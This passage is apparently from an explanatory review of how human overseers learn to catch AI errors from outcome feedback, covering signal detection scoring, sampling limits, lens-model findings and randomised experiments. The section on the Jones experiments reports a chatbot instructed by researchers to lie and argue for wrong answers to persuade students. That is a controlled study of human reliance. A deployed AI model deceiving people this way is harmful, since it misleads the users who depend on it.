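# How quickly people learn to catch AI errors when told the right answers

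## What an overseer can learn from being told the right answer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something goes wrong. Examples include a senior radiologist auditing the findings of a scan-reading program and an editor checking an AI-written summary against its source. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now treat it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it can easily fail because overseers may not notice inaccurate outputs. Here, an overseer is anyone who judges whether an AI system's output is right.

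One way to improve overseers is to tell them the right answer after each judgement. Psychologists call this outcome feedback. It requires ground truth, which is a correct answer that somebody has established independently of both the overseer and the AI under review.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge an AI's answers over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They marked the answer as correct or wrong and immediately learned whether they had judged it correctly. In the group where high confidence went with right answers, participants' accuracy rose from 62% over the first ten rounds to 86% over the last ten.

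People in that group had learned how to read the confidence figure, not how to count dots better. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the animation gave no clue to whether the AI was right.

### Trust, cues and content

An overseer who is told the right answers may learn any of three things. One is how much to trust the system in general, based on how often it errs. Another is which visible cues tend to accompany its errors, such as a low confidence score or a missing citation. The third is how to spot the mistake in the content itself, such as a dropped minus sign or a reference to a repealed statute.

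Li and Steyvers designed their experiment so that general trust alone would earn nothing. The AI was right exactly half the time, and a participant who always believed it, or never did, would have scored about 50%. Their model of the participants also keeps trust and cue reading apart. If *q* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* the probability that a participant gives to the AI being right, then

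log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

Here *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in every answer alike, and *w* is the weight that the participant puts on the confidence figure. The average participant began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Someone with those values thinks an answer with 50% stated confidence is about 65% likely to be right, one with 90% confidence about 89%, and one with 10% confidence about 29%. Feedback can change *b*, *w* or both, neither of which concerns the dots themselves.

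Knowledge of content is harder to demonstrate, since a person can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. One check is to ask the overseer to name the mistake, which few experiments with people do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this check on AI models overseeing restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. A rejection counted as a "right-reason hit" only if the model named the requirement that the recommendation broke. The models did so in 98% of catches.

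The kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse because each can raise a person's overall accuracy. In an extreme case, one of the assistants that Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* was always wrong. A student who always distrusted it could get any two-option question right by picking the other option, without finding any flaw in the assistant's argument. With an adviser that is right nine times in ten, the same habit would make the student wrong nine times in ten on such questions.

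### Scoring an overseer

Signal detection theory can separate how readily an overseer suspects errors from how well they perceive them. It began in research on hearing and vision, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that every output seems more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer chooses a threshold of suspicion and marks every output above it as wrong.

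Two rates describe the result. The catch rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer marks as wrong. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer marks as wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that turn these rates into separate measures of sensitivity (*d′*, "d-prime") and threshold (*c*):

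*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64. Sensitivity is how much more suspicious wrong outputs seem than correct ones, on average, measured in standard deviations. A sensitivity of zero means the overseer cannot tell them apart. The value of *c* is positive when the overseer is reluctant to object and negative when the overseer objects readily.

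Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | Correct outputs flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 16 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.24 |

For Reviewer A, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. For Reviewer B, it is −0.84 − (−1.64) = 0.80. Both reviewers are 80% accurate, but Reviewer A catches four times as many errors and has about twice the sensitivity. Someone who approved everything without reading it would also be 80% accurate, and would be more accurate if errors were rarer.

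Suppose a few rounds of feedback make Reviewer B more suspicious but no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. If *c* falls to zero while *d′* stays at 0.80, Reviewer B catches about 13 of the 20 wrong outputs and flags about 28 of the 80 correct ones. The catch rate has more than tripled, but accuracy has dropped to roughly two thirds. The feedback would look like a success in a study that reported only catches and like a failure in one that reported only accuracy.

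Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a changed threshold, which calls for a different remedy from failing perception. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the most susceptible AI overseer went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the accompanying account of the work grew more detailed, though the overseers' detection of real errors stayed near perfect. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a threshold that favours accepting advice improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can harm it when the person is more accurate.

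Real reviewers can perform somewhat like Reviewer B. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, with false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. This gives a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7, which means the experts had some ability to detect errors but were quite reluctant to flag them. They also did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

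*d′* is independent of the reviewer's threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct outputs, and confirming this requires graded ratings rather than plain right-or-wrong judgements. The formula also fails if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers commonly add half an item to each count and one to each total before dividing. Small samples are a bigger problem, because a single catch can change the result noticeably. If Reviewer A had caught 17 errors instead of 16, *d′* would have been 1.88 instead of 1.68.

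A rise in *d′* means that greater suspicion can't be the full explanation, but it doesn't show whether people are judging an answer's content or relying on a label attached to it. In the dots experiment, the group with a sensible confidence signal went from catching 52% of wrong answers with 28% false alarms to catching 82% with 10%. Computed from those group rates, *d′* rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, and all of that gain came from the signal. Only a test that removes the label, or asks people to name the mistake, can show whether they are judging the content.

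Reliance, meaning how often the overseer goes along with the AI, is another separate quantity. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts it only where the person's own answer differed from the AI's, since agreement doesn't show whether the person followed the AI. The paper then divides the resulting losses into those from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and those from following it on the wrong items. It reanalyses an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI too often, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advice to trust the AI less would hardly have helped them.

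Calibration, finally, is how closely an overseer's stated confidence matches how often their judgements are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups judgements by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time, always stating 90% confidence gives an error of 0.10, while always stating 80% gives an error of zero, even though constant confidence doesn't help identify which judgements are wrong. Some researchers also say that people "calibrate" to an AI when their reliance on it comes to match its track record. This is general trust, and it doesn't ensure that people's stated confidence matches the accuracy of their own judgements.

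### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots accuracy, or preferably *d′*, against the number of items the overseer has judged with feedback. It has a start, a slope and a plateau, and a study needs a different method to establish each.

Measuring people's starting performance, before any feedback, requires items without answers attached, because learning can begin almost at once. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learned to predict an AI's decisions from explanations, and the group with fully correct explanations was reliably above chance by the seventh training item. Using the first ten graded items as the baseline would have meant counting new learning as prior skill.

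To estimate the slope of a learning curve, *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* (Howard, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) asks for at least three measurements, and it recommends plotting each learner's curve as well as the average. Psychologists have long known that an average can make sudden learning look gradual. Ten reviewers might all guess at 50% accuracy until they find a rule, then score 90%. If one finds the rule after 5 items, another after 10, and so on up to 50, their average rises by four points every five items, even though no one improved gradually. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* raises this objection to graphs in its own field, and *Slow or sudden* describes the same masking in animal experiments. An average slope predicts how a group will do after a given number of items, but it may not describe any member of the group.

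A plateau is the level at which further graded items bring no measurable gain, and a study has to continue well past that point to show one. Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate MRI learning curves*, had 14 trainee doctors read 200 prostate scans with immediate feedback on each. Agreement with the experts' verdict rose by 24 to 30 percentage points over the first 50 scans and levelled off after 69 to 75. The plateau is believable because the trainees read about 125 more scans without further gain. They all read the scans in the same order, so a dip between scans 100 and 150 may reflect harder cases as much as tired readers. The trainees judged scans rather than AI outputs, but research on overseers needs the same design.

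It is less clear why the trainees stopped improving. By the end, they agreed with the reference verdict about as well as two experts had agreed with each other, and those experts had initially differed on 19% of the scans. Such a plateau may reflect the limits of the answer key rather than the learner. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement lasts after feedback ends, which is why Howard and colleagues want a further test after a delay.

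### Feedback and its neighbours

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, define outcome feedback as the correct response after each case. Studies often combine it with other kinds of help. Instruction tells people in advance which features matter and how to use them. An explanation, usually from the AI system itself, describes how the system reached a particular output and is given before the person judges. In unscored practice, people work through items without learning how they did. When a training course mixes these and reviewers improve, nobody can tell which part caused the improvement.

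In the experiment with explanations, every group received feedback on 20 training items, but the accuracy of the explanations varied between groups. Only fully correct explanations lifted people above chance during training. Feedback evidently helps only when people can connect it to something reliable. That fits the account by Gaube and colleagues, in which an overseer must have access to telling signs, notice them and interpret them correctly. They list feedback on past outcomes among the aids to interpretation. If an output carries no visible trace of its error, learning the right answer afterwards will teach the overseer little beyond how often the system fails.

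Some of the evidence on learning comes from a related task, spotting text or images made by a machine. As in error-catching, people sort two kinds of item and their judgements can be checked against the truth, but they are judging an item's origin, which doesn't determine whether it is accurate. The same scoring problems arise. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of 136 people judging whether visual evidence was AI-made, reports both raw accuracy and balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of item. Reviewer A would have a balanced accuracy of 80% and Reviewer B 57.5%. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) reports that participants' ratings of texts as human or machine-written drifted early in a session and then settled, and interprets this as a sign that exposure improves detection. But average ratings of the human and machine texts did not differ significantly,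 and a moving threshold would also produce a general drift without separating the two.

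## How many graded examples learning should take in theory

Statistics limits how fast anyone can learn from outcome feedback. Each graded output is one sample of the system's successes and failures, and a person who has seen only a few can't know much about the system, however closely they pay attention. People also learn more slowly than this limit allows, for reasons psychologists were studying long before chatbots existed. Together, the statistics and the psychology give rough predictions that experiments on AI can test.

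### Sampling limits

Suppose a vendor claims that a system is 90% accurate, and an overseer suspects that it is only 80% accurate. The overseer grades *n* outputs and counts the errors. They accept a 5% risk of condemning a system that really is 90% accurate, and they want an 80% chance of exposing one that is 80% accurate. The standard approximation for the number of items is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

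On the standard bell curve, 1.645 and 0.842 are the points that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. In 69 outputs, the overseer should expect about 7 errors from the better system and 14 from the worse one, and the dividing line between them is about 11 errors. The number of outputs needed also depends on the overseer's starting assumption. An overseer who assumes 80% accuracy until the evidence points to 90% needs about 83 outputs.

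The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Claimed accuracy | Suspected accuracy | Graded items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 95% | 90% | 150 |
| 99% | 98% | 793 |

The first row uses exact probabilities because the approximation is poor for very small samples. An overseer can recognize a terrible system almost at once, but could work with a very good one for weeks without enough evidence to notice that its error rate had doubled.

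To learn what a particular kind of error looks like, people need to see an example. If an error type occurs in 1% of outputs, the chance of seeing at least one example in *n* items is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 298 items. Seeing at least three examples, so that people can compare them, takes about 628 items for the same 95% chance. If an error type occurs once in a thousand outputs, a 95% chance of seeing even one example takes about 3,000 items.

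Reviewers of the same system can also see different numbers of errors by chance. At a 5% error rate, 50 items contain 2.5 errors on average, but about 8% of reviewers see none (0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077), and about 10% see five or more. A reviewer who sees none has no reason to doubt the system, while one who sees five or more would put its error rate at 10% or higher. The dots experiment by Li and Steyvers avoided this problem because its AI was wrong half the time, so 50 rounds included 25 errors. Organisations that can't wait for errors to occur naturally can add some deliberately.

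Most experiments on people working with AI have been short. The 74 studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed had a median of 30 trials and typically gave no outcome feedback. Even with feedback, 21% of participants would have seen no errors in 30 trials with a system that errs 5% of the time. With 30 graded items, even an ideal statistician would detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% only about 39% of the time.

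Learning whether a particular cue predicts errors takes its own sample of graded items. Suppose 20% of outputs lack a citation, and 30% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. By the same kind of approximation, it takes about 72 graded items to establish that a missing citation predicts errors, and only about 14 of those items would lack one. Weaker cues take more items, and a person who watches ten possible cues will probably find one that seems to predict errors just by chance.

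These figures are based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the overseer learns only from right-or-wrong verdicts. If a system misreads one template and spoils a whole batch of thirty, the batch is closer to one observation than to thirty. But overseers may need fewer examples if they see corrections, which can carry much more information than verdicts. A lawyer who learns that an answer relied on a repealed statute can immediately start checking every statute. The sampling limits therefore apply most to general trust and to cues whose connection with error isn't obvious, and least to knowledge of content.

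### Learning from several imperfect cues

An overseer usually has several signs of error, none of them reliable. The lens model, which grew out of psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, describes how well a person combines such cues. For example, an editor might rate the accuracy of AI-written summaries using the system's stated confidence, the number of citations and the share of figures that also appear in the source. An expert would later give each summary a true accuracy score.

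The analysis fits two formulas to the same three cues. One predicts the expert's scores, and its correlation with them, *R*ₑ, measures how predictable accuracy is from these cues. The other predicts the editor's ratings, and its correlation with them, *R*ₛ, measures how consistently the editor applies a rule. The correlation between the two formulas' predictions, *G*, shows how well the editor's weights match the correct ones. Finally, *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. The editor's achievement, *r*ₐ, is the correlation between the ratings and the true scores:

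*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

If *C* is zero, the second half of the equation is zero. An editor with *G* = 0.9 and *R*ₛ = 0.8, working where *R*ₑ = 0.7, then has an achievement of 0.50. Perfect weights alone would raise it to 0.56, and perfect consistency alone to 0.63. With both, achievement would be 0.70, the highest these cues allow.

The model captures little about general trust, because an editor's correlation stays the same if they rate every summary ten points too high. Learning to read cues appears in *G* and *R*ₛ. Knowledge of content would appear mostly in *C*, since an editor who spots a dropped minus sign is using information that the three cues leave out.

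The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. People did fairly well, with an average achievement of 0.55. But formulas fitted to their own judgements averaged 0.64, because a formula applies a person's rule the same way every time. Some of what a reviewer could gain from practice may therefore come from applying a rule more consistently rather than from learning a better one.

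The results on learning are less encouraging for outcome feedback. Where researchers had measured performance in both the first and last blocks of trials, achievement rose from 0.41 to 0.59 over an average of 103 trials. The gains by type of feedback were:

| Feedback | Tasks | Average trials | Achievement at start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 77 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome feedback | 99 | 115 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
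| Information about one's own rule | 25 | 74 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Information about the task | 33 | 105 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Task information tells people how the cues relate to the truth, for example that a missing citation matters twice as much as low confidence. The raw gains are hard to compare, because groups that started lower had more room to improve and some tasks combined several kinds of feedback. After adjusting for starting level and task features, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback helped. Task information did help people match and apply the right weights, though its effect on achievement wasn't statistically significant. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and also reports that task information was the most effective feedback.

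One reason outcome feedback can fail is that a good rule sometimes gives a wrong answer when cues are imperfect. Suppose a reviewer correctly treats low confidence as a warning sign, flags an output and learns that it was fine. If the reviewer revises the rule after each such surprise, they will apply it less consistently, and *R*ₛ will fall. This fits earlier studies that Karelaia and Hogarth cite, in which outcome feedback helped in simple tasks with about two cues but not in complex and uncertain ones.

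The conclusion about outcome feedback rests on comparisons between studies, and only ten of the tasks had no feedback. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier pooled analyses did not correct for measurement error and other artefacts of study design, which may have distorted their conclusions about what makes performance vary. The working paper gives reason to doubt that a long series of right answers will teach people to weigh many cues, though it doesn't show that outcome feedback is useless.

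People also matched the correct weights less well when there were more than three cues (*G* of 0.71, compared with 0.88). When cues overlapped heavily, people in learning studies scored 0.83 on a combined measure of matching and consistency, compared with 0.46 in studies without learning trials. When cues were independent, the two figures were 0.73 and 0.72. If the same holds for AI outputs, reviewers should learn faster when errors come with several signs at once, such as low confidence, vague wording and missing sources. But the comparison for overlapping cues involves only 25 tasks.

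### Kind and wicked learning environments

The arithmetic so far assumes that the overseer learns the truth about a fair sample of outputs. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) addresses cases where that assumption fails, by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they use what they learned. The two settings match in a kind environment, apart from random error, but differ systematically in a wicked one, where a larger sample may not help.

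Their opening example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because his hands were spreading the disease. Review can go wrong in a similar way if a second checker sees the first reviewer's flag and tends to agree with it. The "correct answer" then partly reflects the flag, and the first reviewer becomes more confident without being really tested.

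Other mismatches arise without anyone's influence. A software update may replace the errors a reviewer has learned to spot with new ones. A reviewer may also rely on a feature unrelated to accuracy, such as polished prose.

Selective feedback is probably the most common mismatch in ordinary work. A company may investigate only the outputs its reviewers challenge, or hear only about accepted outputs that later cause problems. Reviewers A and B from the scoring example show how much either arrangement hides. Reviewer A flagged 32 of the 100 outputs, 16 of them correctly, and Reviewer B flagged 8 of the same outputs, 4 of them correctly.

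If reviewers A and B learn the truth only about outputs they challenged, each finds that half of their challenges were justified. Their feedback looks the same, although A missed 4 errors and B missed 16. If they instead learn the truth only about outputs they accepted, A finds 4 errors among 68 outputs and B finds 16 among 92, which gives B good reason to become more suspicious. But neither reviewer learns about false alarms this way, so B can't tell from the feedback when to stop becoming more suspicious.

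Selective feedback can also preserve a mistaken belief indefinitely. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after an early bad experience and so never collect the evidence that would correct them. If a warning sign indicates a real error half the time, a reviewer who gives up on it when the first two flags prove unjustified will do so in one case out of four. That reviewer will never discover the mistake if they learn the right answer only for outputs they challenge.

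People find it hard to correct for what they haven't seen. Hogarth and colleagues argue that people tend to assume the setting they learned in matches the one they face, and that even in principle it is unclear how to adjust for missing observations. The more practical remedy is to build a kind environment. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched simulated outcomes one after another then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. For AI review, the equivalent would be to establish the truth for a random sample of outputs, whether or not a reviewer had challenged them.

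If the answer key is wrong 10% of the time, at random, a 90% accurate system appears to be 82% accurate and an 80% accurate one appears to be 74% accurate. Telling them apart then takes about 157 items instead of 69. The effect on learning to recognise errors is worse. If 5% of outputs are really wrong, the same key marks 14% as wrong. Only about a third of those contain a real error, so a reviewer who studied them for common features would mostly be studying good outputs.

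Berger and colleagues name delay as another obstacle, along with noise and missing or opaque cues. A reviewer who judges 40 outputs a day and waits ten working days for the answers will have judged 400 before the first correction arrives. By then they may not remember what made an output look acceptable, and the system may have changed.

### Why feedback can make people worse

Even accurate and timely feedback sometimes makes people perform worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons from studies that gave people feedback on their performance. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical recipient ahead of about 66% of those who received none. But more than a third of the feedback interventions reduced performance, and sampling error couldn't explain this. Whether the feedback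 reported success or failure made no difference on average.

Kluger and DeNisi (1998) argue in *Feedback Interventions* that people compare feedback with a goal and work on the gaps they notice. Feedback can help them close a gap when it directs attention to the task, but feedback that directs attention to the self, such as praise or harsh criticism, uses up mental effort and stirs emotions that interfere with the work. Feedback had less favourable effects on complex and unfamiliar tasks, so the people who most need it may benefit least.

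Feedback to someone reviewing AI output can direct attention to the output, as in "This total omits the March invoice," or to the reviewer's standing, as in "You ranked 34th of 40 reviewers this week." Kluger and DeNisi recommend tying feedback to clear goals set in advance, and testing whether it works instead of assuming it does.

This evidence is only loosely relevant to giving people the answer to each item, because the review covers many forms of feedback and its theory is mainly about motivation rather than learning. A closer example is a device that the psychologist Sidney Pressey built before the computer era, which showed students at once whether each multiple-choice answer was right. He reported that it improved learning in most cases but reduced it in some, including Russian vocabulary.

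### What the shape of the curve implies

Psychologists often describe improvement with one of two formulas. Let *A*₀ be accuracy at the start, *A*∞ the eventual limit and *n* the number of graded items. The exponential curve is

*A*(*n*) = *A*∞ − (*A*∞ − *A*₀) · e^(−*n*/*τ*)

and the power-law curve is

*A*(*n*) = *A*∞ − (*A*∞ − *A*₀) · (1 + *n*)^(−*b*)

On an exponential curve, each item closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, and *τ* sets how many items it takes to close a given share of the gap. Learning follows this curve on average when a person corrects a belief by a fixed share of each prediction error, as in models that researchers have fitted to people's use of AI confidence scores. On a power-law curve, each item closes a smaller fraction of the remaining gap than the one before, and *b* sets how quickly that fraction shrinks.

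The difference is easy to miss in a short study. Take two learners who both start at 60% accuracy, have a limit of 90% and reach 75% after 50 items:

| Graded items | Exponential learner | Power-law learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 63.9% | 70.3% |
| 50 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 76.7% |
| 200 | 88.1% | 78.2% |
| 400 | 89.9% | 79.6% |

The exponential learner levels off close to the limit. The power-law learner gains quickly, then seems to stop about ten points below the limit. It is still improving, but by only 1.4 points between items 200 and 400. Detecting that gain with the error risks used earlier would take about 10,500 test judgements at each of those two stages, so most studies would report a plateau. For practical purposes they would be right, because the power-law learner would need about 240 million items to reach 89%, while the exponential learner would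 need about 245 items.

A plateau therefore means different things under the two formulas. If learning is exponential, a plateau suggests that people have learned what they can from the feedback and need better cues or instruction to improve further. If learning follows a power law, there is more to learn, but people won't learn much of it from another few hundred items.

Group averages can't show whether individuals follow an exponential or a power-law learning curve. If everyone learns exponentially but at different rates, the fast learners finish early and most of the later improvement comes from the slow ones, so the average improvement slows much as it would under a power law. Neither curve fits someone who suddenly discovers a rule.

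### Predictions for the evidence on AI

When a system is much worse than people expected, their general trust in it should change quickly, within about ten graded items in an extreme case. Detecting differences of ten percentage points should take dozens of items, and detecting differences of one or two points should take hundreds. People may change their minds sooner, but they will then often be wrong about which system is better.

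Outcome feedback should work best when one visible cue, such as a confidence score, predicts errors well. When accuracy depends on many weak cues, outcome feedback alone should help little, and telling people which cues matter should help more. If people improved a lot on a task with many cues after being told only whether each answer was right, that would be evidence against the lens model findings.

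Sessions of 30 to 50 items should rarely teach anyone to recognise an error type that occurs in 1% of outputs, since most participants won't see an example. If people clearly improved at catching such errors, that would suggest they had learned something more general, such as a habit of checking sources, or that they already had the knowledge and only needed a reason to use it.

Selective feedback should change reviewers' threshold for objecting more than it changes their sensitivity. Reviewers who hear only about the outputs they challenged will learn of their false alarms but not their misses, which should make them more reluctant to object. Those who hear only about the outputs they accepted should become more willing to object.

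## Randomised comparisons of reviewers with and without feedback

A person who judges AI outputs better at the end of a session than at the start may have learned from feedback or just got used to the task. To tell these apart, researchers can randomly assign some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none, but they rarely do. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, of which only 6 gave any outcome feedback.

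The experiments that do make this comparison cover quite different tasks, from resisting a chatbot's arguments to inspecting simulated products. They show fairly consistently that feedback changes how much people follow an AI system, but there is less evidence that it helps people recognise errors.

### A chatbot with a track record

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. They rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of these questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

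The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. It established a track record over four introductory conversations by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth and final conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Reliance here means going along with the chatbot after an initial disagreement.

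In the first experiment, all 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, 95% of those with an always-right chatbot switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those whose chatbot was right half the time and 61% of those with an always-wrong one, even though it had just been wrong four times in a row. Each student had been very unsure about the final question, so about 40% would have switched by chance.

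The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students and no feedback. This time the switching rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the chatbot's record made no difference.

Because these experiments took place at different times, the two groups of students might have differed in other ways. The third experiment dealt with this by assigning 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. It also varied whether the chatbot had always been right or always been wrong, and whether it held a conversation or gave a one-line hint naming an answer. This time, the final question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

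| | Chatbot previously always right | Chatbot previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied on the chatbot far more if it had a good record. Without feedback, they relied on it less if it had a good record (38% versus 48%), but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

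Jones and colleagues registered their predictions before analysing the data, and many failed. They expected people to sense that a chatbot was unreliable even without feedback, but all four tests of this in the second experiment and another in the third came out negative. They also expected people to learn more about the chatbot's reliability from a conversation than from a bare hint. The third experiment didn't support this on its main measure, with or without feedback.

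The results for the half-right chatbot were less clear. In the first experiment, the always-right chatbot changed students' confidence significantly more than the half-right one did, but the difference in switching was not significant. The half-right and always-wrong chatbots did not differ significantly on either measure. When the researchers compared the first two experiments, feedback clearly widened the gap between the always-right and always-wrong chatbots. Its effect on the gap between the always-right and half-right ones was uncertain (*p* = 0.23 for switching and 0.14 for confidence), and the groups may have been too small to detect it. The firmest result therefore comes from a comparison with an always-wrong chatbot, and few real systems are always wrong.

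Everyone in the fourth experiment got feedback, so it can't show what feedback adds. It compared a chatbot with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers gave them. Across all conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the final conversation, 90% switched if the chatbot had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, and the predicted benefit of a good record was not significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often knew too little to defend even a correct answer, so their explanations may have undermined their record.

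Trust in the chatbot was high from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer before they had any evidence of its accuracy. After four correct answers, this rose to 90%, but not significantly. In the first experiment, where students also received feedback, reliance fell over the four introductory conversations from 77% to 54% with the half-right chatbot and from 56% to 35% with the always-wrong one. In the second experiment, without feedback, reliance did not change systematically.

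The researchers conclude that people mostly lose trust in a chatbot as they see its errors, and gain little from seeing its successes. But their test for a gain was not quite fair, because the chatbot was defending the truth in most first conversations and in only about half of the final ones. A better-matched comparison, which the researchers had not planned, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may add some trust. Four graded conversations were enough to change how much people relied on the chatbot. This fits the statistical argument that people can recognise a terrible system within about ten graded items.

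### Distrust or error-finding

Students' responses to the one-line hints are the most direct evidence that they could come to distrust a bad chatbot without finding a flaw in its arguments. Students with feedback followed hints from a previously reliable source 25% of the time and from a previously unreliable one 6% of the time. Because a hint contains no reasoning to check, this difference can only come from what they had learned about the source.

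The conversations in the third experiment suggest the same thing. Since the chatbot's final answer was always wrong, the share of students who rejected it is a catch rate. Feedback raised this rate from 52% to 79% among students whose chatbot had always been wrong until then, but lowered it from 62% to 33% among those whose chatbot had always been right. Neither comparison was among the registered tests, but with about 50 students in each group, each difference is roughly three times its standard error. Feedback made students more willing to believe a chatbot that had been right, so more of them accepted its wrong final answer. If they had learned to spot bad arguments, the catch rate should have risen in both cases.

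A catch rate alone can't distinguish students who are better at spotting false answers from students who are more suspicious of every answer. In the first experiment, the chatbot's final answer was correct for about half the students, so a false-alarm rate can be calculated too. Students accepted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones, which gives a catch rate of 18%, a false-alarm rate of 24% and a *d′* of about −0.2. The difference between true and false answers was not significant, so the students showed no sign of being able to tell them apart after four rounds of feedback. Students without feedback in the second experiment couldn't tell them apart either. In the first experiment, 51% of students had the final question right before the conversation and 47% had it right afterwards.

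The test gave students little chance to get better at finding errors, though. The final questions in those two experiments were the ones they knew least about, and the five topics had little in common. Learning that a chatbot was wrong about a sourdough starter won't help anyone judge its claims about a helium balloon. A reviewer who sees the same kind of document every day has a much better chance of recognising a repeated mistake.

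People detected some errors when they already knew the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and final conversations in which people could not tell from the chatbot's record whether it was now telling the truth. Among people who had been 90% confident in their original answer, the chatbot was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. The difference was about one point among those who had been 50% confident.

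Without feedback to confirm them, such doubts did not turn into general distrust. In the third experiment, when students without feedback disagreed with the chatbot in the introductory conversations, they ended up accepting 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Even so, those with the always-wrong chatbot relied on it in the final conversation about as much as those with the always-right one. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Feedback may therefore, among other things, confirm suspicions that people already have.

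Feedback also didn't teach people why the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed the always-wrong chatbot to mislead students. Afterwards, the students who used it rated the likelihood that it had been deliberately instructed to mislead them at 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and the likelihood of honest error at 5.7.

### Telling AI texts from human ones

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts and asked which text in each pair a person had written. Every pair contained one human text and one AI text, so becoming more suspicious of everything can't explain the improvement the researchers found.

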